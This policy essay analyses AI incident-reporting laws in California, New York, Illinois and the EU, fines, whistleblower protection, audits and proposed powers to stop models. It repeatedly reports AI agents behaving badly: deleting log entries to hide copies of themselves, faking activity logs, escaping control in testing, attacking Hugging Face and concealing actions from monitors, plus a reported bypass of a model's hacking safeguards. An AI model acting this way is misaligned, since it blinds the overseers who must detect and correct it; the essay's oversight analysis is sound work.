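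The federal crash order would not have required a report on the construction-zone incidents, because no vehicle hit anything or caused a crash. It also does not require one when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without causing a crash. NHTSA's head complained in July of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). These incidents happen on public roads, often in front of police officers or firefighters, so officials can learn about them without a reporting duty.

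### Crashes and model incidents

Several features of the crash order would work for frontier AI, perhaps most usefully its definition of notice. SB 53 doesn't define the "discovery" that starts its 15-day reporting period. Under NHTSA's definition, an unverified complaint from a victim would be enough to start it. It would then matter much less whether OpenAI first learned of the Hugging Face attack from its own alert or from Hugging Face.

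NHTSA's triggers are also easy to recognise. A company can check whether an airbag went off without having to estimate whether the crash materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The events that LawAI wants California to add, such as unauthorised access to unreleased weights, are nearly as clear, but identifying deception takes much more judgement.

A regulator could also copy the two reporting deadlines, the duty to send updates, and the form with fixed fields. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours, so the paperwork would be trivial for a frontier developer, though investigating an incident properly would take far longer.

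NHTSA's practice of publishing crash reports would be harder to copy for AI. The agency justifies it partly by arguing that police forces and crash databases already make most of the information public. Nobody outside an AI company has the log of a failed test, and a full account might show others how to get round a safeguard. A regulator could withhold only the technical details and still publish the date, the developer and the type of incident, which is more than SB 53 guarantees the public.

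AI incident counts would need a measure of use, just as crash counts need miles. The California attorney general's count of OpenAI's losses of control is far higher than the number of incidents Anthropic reported in July, but nobody can tell whose models are safer without knowing how many tests each company ran, how dangerous the tests were and how hard it looked for failures. Hours of agent activity, the obvious measure, would count an hour spent attacking a practice network the same as an hour spent sorting invoices. Miles vary too, but the IIHS researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers in the same cities and leave out the freeways. AI has no similar baseline, because there is no accepted normal rate at which a model deceives its developer.

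The largest difference is that people outside the company are more likely to know about a crash. A crash leaves a damaged car, and often a police report, an insurance claim and another driver with a different story. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the Level 4 reports they studied and assumed that companies had not concealed any, because a fatal crash would have drawn heavy press coverage. That assumption was reasonable for cars, but if an AI developer reported no deception by its model, an official could not safely assume that nothing had been concealed, because only a few employees might know about it.

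Some AI incidents resemble crashes in that an outside victim, such as Hugging Face, can report them. But if an agent deletes its logs on its developer's own servers, there is no outside victim to report it.

A company can hold the most important evidence about a crash even when there were witnesses. In the Cruise case, officials knew about the collision from the start, but the clearest record of the dragging was the car's own video. They could ask for the rest of the footage because they knew there had been a crash. Officials might not know about an incident inside an AI laboratory, and so wouldn't know to ask the company for evidence.

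## Finding and punishing failures to report

A developer whose agent misbehaves on the company's own servers may be able to keep the incident secret, so whether it reports depends partly on the consequences it expects for staying silent.

### The price of silence

Let R be what it costs a developer to report an incident, p the chance that someone finds out if it stays silent, F the fine for not reporting, and L everything else it loses if caught, such as customers and the trust of regulators. A firm moved only by money reports when

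R < p(F + L)

The form itself costs almost nothing. R consists mostly of what may follow: engineers and lawyers spend weeks answering questions, a product launch slips, or a plaintiff gets hold of the report. Suppose this comes to $10 million, the chance of discovery is one in two, and the fine is $1 million, the maximum in California. In millions of dollars,

10 < 0.5 × (1 + L)

so reporting pays only if L is more than $19 million. With no fine at all, the figure would be $20 million, so the fine makes very little difference. It would not be enough by itself even if discovery were certain, because paying $1 million is cheaper than losing $10 million.

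A million dollars is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 percent.

Even this calculation overstates the expected fine, because a company can be found out and never fined. The attorney general has to sue and then show that the event met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. If the attorney general succeeds in one out of five cases that come to light, the expected fine in the example drops from $500,000 to $100,000. L stays about the same, since customers and journalists react without waiting for a judgment.

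The model leaves out much of what motivates developers to report. Some engineers and executives want outsiders to know when something has gone wrong, whatever the consequences. A developer that hopes to sell to governments, or expects to deal with the same regulator for years, also has reason to protect its reputation, even when a single failure to report would probably go unnoticed. In principle, L should include this, but nobody could estimate it reliably.

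Individuals may also fear prosecution more than their employer fears a fine. In 2016 hackers copied the records of 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. The state AI laws don't make failing to report a crime, so an employee of an AI company would normally have to mislead investigators or actively hide something to face charges like Sullivan's.

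### The fines

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 both set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and both expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations.

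New York originally set its maximum fines ten times as high. Before the legislature amended the RAISE Act, they were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table applies each fine to the example above, with R at $10 million and p at one half.

| Fine for not reporting | Maximum | Reporting pays if other losses exceed |
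|---|---|---|
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $19 million |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $17 million |
| New York before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | $10 million |
| New York before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | Nothing; the fine is enough |

Fines can add up across states and incidents. From January, a developer that hides one incident could owe $1 million in each of the three states. According to the California attorney general's complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. If all of these incidents had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum fine in California would have been over $80 million, but most probably fall outside SB 53's narrow definition.

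The European Commission can impose a far heavier fine, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, and even a one-in-ten chance of paying it would outweigh the $10 million cost of reporting. The fine is large enough to deter companies from failing to report, so the weakness in Europe's rules is the uncertain definition of a serious incident.

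Unlike the federal crash-reporting order for driverless cars, the state laws don't add a daily penalty for a late incident report. A developer that misses California's 15-day deadline has broken the law, but the statute sets no further penalty for continued delay. A court might treat a long delay as more severe, but a daily penalty would give the developer a clearer reason to report even after missing the deadline.

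New York and Illinois have made it easier to prove that a report was late. Their 72-hour deadline can start running when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A prosecutor can therefore point to what the engineers knew, even if the company never formally decided that it had an incident. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when it started.

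#### Smaller developers

The fines in the table apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

LawAI wrote in January 2026 that the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was large. If so, xAI had a duty to report in California but could not be fined for neglecting it. xAI is probably large now, because it became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and an affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up with little revenue still could not be fined for failing to report.

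California's attorney general might still be able to act against such a company. The state's unfair competition law lets public prosecutors seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. Nobody seems to have tested this argument for an unreported AI incident, and a $2,500 penalty would deter few companies.

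### How an authority might find out

A higher fine helps only if there is some chance of catching a failure to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that argues against using SB 53 as a federal model, says the law provides no systematic way to check that companies comply. The group says enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

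#### Employees

In the earlier example, an engineer found that an agent had been deleting log entries to hide copies of itself. Her employer might decide that this was not a critical safety incident and file no report. If she then speaks up, how well California law protects her depends on what she believes, what her job is and whom she tells.

California's general whistleblower statute protects an employee in any job who has reasonable cause to believe that her company broke the law by not reporting an incident. It covers her if she tells a government agency or someone at the company with authority over her or the problem. LawAI points out that by reporting the company's failure to report, she in effect reports the incident too. She may have to wait, though, because the company hasn't broken the 15-day rule until the 15 days are up.

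She might instead accept that the company had no duty to report but still think the agent is dangerous. SB 53 added protection for this situation, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

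LawAI finds it unclear who is covered. The law could be read to include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill.

The high threshold for a catastrophic risk may also deter employees from reporting, since they must judge whether a danger would reach it. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but New York's general law covers contractors and dangers to even one person, so an engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California.

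Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger of this kind to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not name Cal OES, even though that office receives the company's own incident reports. Illinois does name its emergency management agency. METR notes that Illinois also changed its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of SB 315 without specifying who must receive it, so the change may protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

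A more serious gap in California is that neither SB 53 nor the state's general statute protects contractors. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests and to evaluate their safety, so contractors see many of the failures first. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but they would have to report without knowing whether the court would agree. Outside evaluation firms have no protection either, even if they take part in a government investigation.

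If the company fires a protected employee, she can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case goes on, and may order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. These remedies are strong, but she must be willing to take a very rich company to court. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

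SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and each quarter it must share disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a given disclosure. Such a channel might have helped at OpenAI, where in May one team saw agents using the internet without permission, but in July the leaders of the security team did not know about the agents' messages. Even with the channel, directors might not have heard about the problem until the next quarter.

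LawAI also points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for what she reported. Someone who reports a hunch in good faith and is then identified may have no claim under the new rules.

#### Auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois will require audits. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it each year. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must grant access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

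METR describes this as an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework and issued the required reports on its models. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass.

The audit may not directly cover unreported incidents either. The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. The legislators may not have intended this. Another clause lets developers follow a federal law instead only if that law requires equivalent audits that include "critical safety incident reporting", which would make little sense if Illinois's own audits left incident reporting out.

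An auditor could still find an unreported incident. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it, so an auditor has good reason to request the internal incident log and check what the developer did about each entry. Section 10 also includes the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. A competent auditor should ask the developer to explain any escape that appears in the log but not in the summaries.

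Any such finding would reach the state slowly. After receiving the audit report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, which it also sends to the agency and the attorney general. The state might learn of a February 2028 escape only in 2029, with the details redacted. The audit is probably most useful for making staff more careful about what they leave out of the log, because they expect someone to read it the next year.

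#### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

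In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators could find things that officials wouldn't know to ask about. METR discovered that agents had faked some of their activity logs only after the Hugging Face attack was public. An evaluator inside the company might notice faked logs while the company is still deciding whether to report them.

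AI evaluators are less independent of the companies they examine than bank examiners are. A bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them. AI evaluators have access because the company agreed to give it, and the state reporting laws don't require them to report incidents they discover to an authority. If an evaluator reported an incident without the company's consent, SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect the evaluator's organisation. Legislators could fix both problems by requiring evaluators to report the incidents they find and protecting them when they do.

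#### Victims and the public

Members of the public can use Cal OES's portal too, but the office doesn't have to review what they send. They will also rarely have the facts the form asks for, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model and why it meets the legal definition.

Victims and independent researchers have done better so far, as the discoveries about OpenAI's agents show. But when Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not say publicly whose agents they were. An agent's developer would be easier to identify if the agent carried a token naming the developer, as the Stanford group proposed in 2021, and could not remove it.

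None of this helps with an incident that never leaves the developer's computers. To see how much that matters, suppose that an employee would expose a hidden incident 20 percent of the time, an auditor 10 percent and a victim 60 percent, each independently of the others. These figures are invented. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.71

If the incident has no victim, the chance is

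1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

With R at $10 million and F at $1 million, reporting the attack on an outsider pays if L exceeds about $13 million, while reporting the internal incident pays only if L exceeds about $35 million. In the second case, p comes entirely from the employee and the auditor, which is why gaps in whistleblower protection matter more for AI than for car crashes.

### What happened under older duties

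Legislators have required companies to report dangerous failures in other industries for decades, and some of the results are discouraging.

#### Medical devices

In 1986 Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that less than 1 percent of hospitals' problems with medical devices were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious the problem, the less likely anyone was to report it. Manufacturers had been required to report problems since 1984, and Congress extended this duty to hospitals in 1990.

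A manufacturer can also conceal what it knows. Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a graft for repairing weakened arteries. It sent the FDA 172 reports of malfunctions and held back 2,628 others, twelve of which involved deaths. The FDA found out after seven of the company's employees sent it an anonymous letter. In 2003 the company pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million.

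In that case p depended largely on seven people who were willing to write a letter, even though the legal duty was clear and there had been thousands of incidents. The payment was more than 90 times California's maximum for an unreported AI incident, but the prospect of paying it had not made the company report, perhaps because managers expected never to be caught.

Other failures go unreported because nobody recognises them. The FDA cleared the first power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts tissue into small pieces, in 1991. In some women treated for fibroids, it spread a cancer that nobody had detected. According to a 2017 GAO report, the FDA received no reports of this until December 2013. Doctors who saw the cancer return had little reason to blame the tool. Similarly, a company may not notice that its model has given subtly bad advice, or planted a flaw in software that fails a year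 later, in which case the threat of a fine would not make it report the failure.

#### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

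The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, as long as it involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

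NASA has since received more than two million reports. The scheme works by lowering R, because a pilot who reports has little to lose and may gain protection. It also collects reports of near misses like United's, which leave no wreckage for investigators to find. The number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and some pilots file mainly to protect themselves.

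SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but Cal OES can pass them to other state agencies, and the Act doesn't stop prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it. Representative Moran's federal bill would prevent that. The aviation scheme suggests that such protection brings in more reports, though the scheme covers individual pilots, not airlines. A company could use the same protection to escape the consequences of its executives' bad decisions by reporting them, so the scheme's exclusion of crimes and accidents is also worth copying.

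#### Data breaches

Breach notification is the older duty most like AI incident reporting, because a company can often keep a stolen database secret. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month a disclosed attack came out, and by about 3.6 percent in the month a withheld one did.

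These figures can go into the inequality. Take a company worth $100 billion and ignore the fine. Disclosure costs it $700 million, and exposure after silence costs $3.6 billion, so it should disclose if

p > 0.7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.19

or roughly one chance in five. That probably understates how tempting silence is, because the withheld attacks tended to be more severe, and part of the larger fall would have happened even if the company had been candid. The researchers estimated that managers in practice disclosed only when investors already saw about a 40 percent likelihood of an attack.

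The calculation also suggests that investors punish concealment far more heavily than any state AI law does. This applies only to publicly traded companies and to incidents that investors care about. If an agent deleted its logs but harmed nobody, the share price might not move.

Data breach disclosure laws seem to do some good even when compliance is imperfect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states that adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. That reduction is modest, but people can do only so much when told that a thief has their details, and a regulator told about a dangerous model may be able to do more.

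### Enforcement so far

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, not that it had failed to report an incident. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the coding model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

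OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests showed this one could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed.

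The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report on the model, so anyone could compare them. Outsiders can't do that with an incident a company never mentioned. Watchdogs will probably keep filing complaints about frameworks and published statements, while unreported incidents come to light through leaks and victims.

Official action began with the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and a subpoena of OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). A subpoena can demand logs, emails and test results, whereas an SB 53 incident report contains a short statement that the company writes itself. Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic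 and that it was "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The state sued OpenAI in November. According to the title of its complaint, it is seeking abatement and an injunction as well as civil penalties. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaks the law's reporting rules, so at least part of the case must rest on other law.

A fine for failing to report the attack itself would be hard to win. Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had already said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attorney general could disagree with Cal OES, especially now that METR has found the faked logs, but OpenAI's lawyers would quote the earlier statement. No fine for an unreported incident seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months.

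New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws take effect in January. New York will have dedicated funding, since large developers must pay the operating costs of the office that administers the RAISE Act. SB 53 charges developers nothing, so Cal OES has to pay its staff from the state budget. New York's office can also write rules that require more information after an incident.

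Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped lead the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it. His group had recently studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. Neither Cal OES nor the New York office appears to have said publicly how many people it has for this work.

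The state may be short of experts as well as money. It is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it has to check, and the companies can usually pay more. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers moved to Cal OES after finishing work on the paper, another moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group moved to OpenAI.

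## What an authority can do after a report

Even if a developer reports an incident on time and somebody at Cal OES understands the report, SB 53 gives the agency no power to make the developer address the danger. Cal OES can read the report, call the developer and pass the report on. By contrast, the person carrying the red flag in 1865 could signal the engine driver to stop.

### What California can and cannot order

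SB 53 allows Cal OES or the attorney general to pass reports from developers and covered employees to other parts of government, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Receiving a report gives the recipients no new powers. If a developer reported that its agent had deleted log entries to hide copies of itself, police could use their existing powers to investigate a computer crime, but nobody could use SB 53 to make the developer switch off the agent, hand over the logs or delay its next model.

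The attorney general can do little more under the Act. The penalty clause, California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15 (2025), allows a lawsuit when a large developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own safety framework. A developer that files an accurate report and leaves the agent running has complied with the incident rule. The attorney general could sue under SB 53 only if the developer had committed to a better response in its framework. Other laws may allow more, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, but a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with an emergency.

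Americans for Responsible Innovation's central criticism is that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model people are already using. The group adds that a developer could in effect admit in its framework to doing almost nothing about such risks, and that it can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since rewritten the Act to follow California's law, which has no such ban.

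The usual reply is that disclosure comes first and produces the evidence for later rules. In the findings reproduced by Emerging Technology Observatory, California's Legislature said that it intended "to create more transparency", that safety would also depend on developers taking due care, and that it might need to legislate again. A legislature that doesn't know which safeguards work may well require bad ones, as Parliament did when it argued over whether the red flag should be carried 60 or 100 yards ahead of the vehicle.

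Events since then partly support the reply. California officials recommended a power to order emergency shutdowns less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect. But the public learned of the incidents behind that recommendation from company announcements, journalists and independent researchers. Cal OES has yet to publish its first annual summary, so there is no sign that the confidential reports contributed. Evidence for a future law also doesn't help with a model that is already dangerous, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to include emergency powers.

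### The European AI Office

The European AI Office can do much more. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request information, access a model to test it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law firm WSGR notes that asking for restriction, withdrawal or recall is for serious cases. Under the Act, this is a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

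If the agent that deleted its logs ran on a model sold in Europe, the office could demand the logs, run its own tests and require a fix before deciding whether the model should stay on the market. It could begin without an incident report.

The EU's July amendments did not postpone these powers. The delay applies to high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

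The EU AI Office has said it will try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office does not appear to have forced any model off the market so far.

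### Stopping a model without a reporting law

The American government has already stopped two frontier models without a reporting statute. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

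The warning came from outside Anthropic. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards that stop the model from helping with hacking. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check who was right.

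The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models less than three weeks after imposing them.

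An American official who wants to stop a model can therefore probably find a law that allows it, at least for a few weeks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that no coherent standard governed when to use this power, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. The order cut off American users only because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities. A company that could check them could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

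### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill with clearer rules on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count if it happened outside structured testing:

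- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

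Only the third condition requires harm. An agent that deleted its logs would clearly meet the second, provided the company also sold the model to customers. A trivial incident, such as an agent working around a blocked website, could meet the fourth. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor incident might justify suspending only a single account.

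However, the Secretary could not act before an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not let the Secretary issue an order because of a capability alone. If a company's tests showed that its model could design a pathogen, the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident before issuing an order.

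Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the bill does apply, since it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents breaking into another company are no longer in one. It could add that a released model also took part.

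Companies must be able to carry out an order for it to work, so the bill requires the department to write rules within 90 days that make companies maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down completely. Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another technical review.

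The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Falling computing prices would weaken this cost test, as they would have weakened SB 1047's, but the Secretary would update this bill's definitions every year.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could defy an order to close its main product, pay the fine and still keep most of that money. The Secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would defy a court order.

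In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and clear statutory process. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm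 would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Lieu's bill would let officials act only after an incident, which may be small, while Anthropic's would let them act without one, but only if an enormous danger were imminent. Neither would let officials act on a model that had behaved well so far but could probably help someone make a weapon in a year's time.

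Anthropic's draft would also make the government's case hard to win. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how much a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from failing to block the model. The draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and Hashim concludes that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

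Timing is another problem. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period starts when they finish their assessment, which may be well after they first notice the danger. The department would then have to prepare its case, and by that time an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about four days, could be over.

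An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that would displace state laws.

| Power to stop a model | Who decides | What they must find | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – |
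| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | European AI Office | A serious case that talks have not settled | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
| Export-control order, June 2026, since lifted | Commerce Secretary | A national security risk, with no published reasons | Apply for a licence or sue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours; go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
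| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Argue against the order in court |

### Objections to stop powers

#### Mistakes

If Anthropic's account of the June order is right, officials took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a minor flaw. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, such a mistake could still last several days, because the Secretary would have five days to answer a company's petition and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer by then, the petition would count as refused. A sudden shutdown can also be dangerous if a hospital or power company relies on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider this when writing the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version.

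Some orders that look like mistakes afterwards will have been sensible when officials issued them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a five-day stop costs everyone affected $500 million and that the attack officials fear would cost $50 billion. The stop is worth it if the chance of the attack is higher than

$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 1 percent

If the chance of a catastrophe were just over 1 percent each time officials ordered a stop, about 99 of every 100 orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. This is a reason to keep stops short and review them quickly, and not to make officials prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But after so many unnecessary orders, officials might lose the power to stop a system before they needed it.

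#### Political misuse

In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the company had refused to loosen contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the export order arrived four months later, some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. There is no public proof of this, and Politico reported that the White House had also restricted OpenAI's models. But because the order was secret and followed no published standard, the government could not easily dispel the suspicion.

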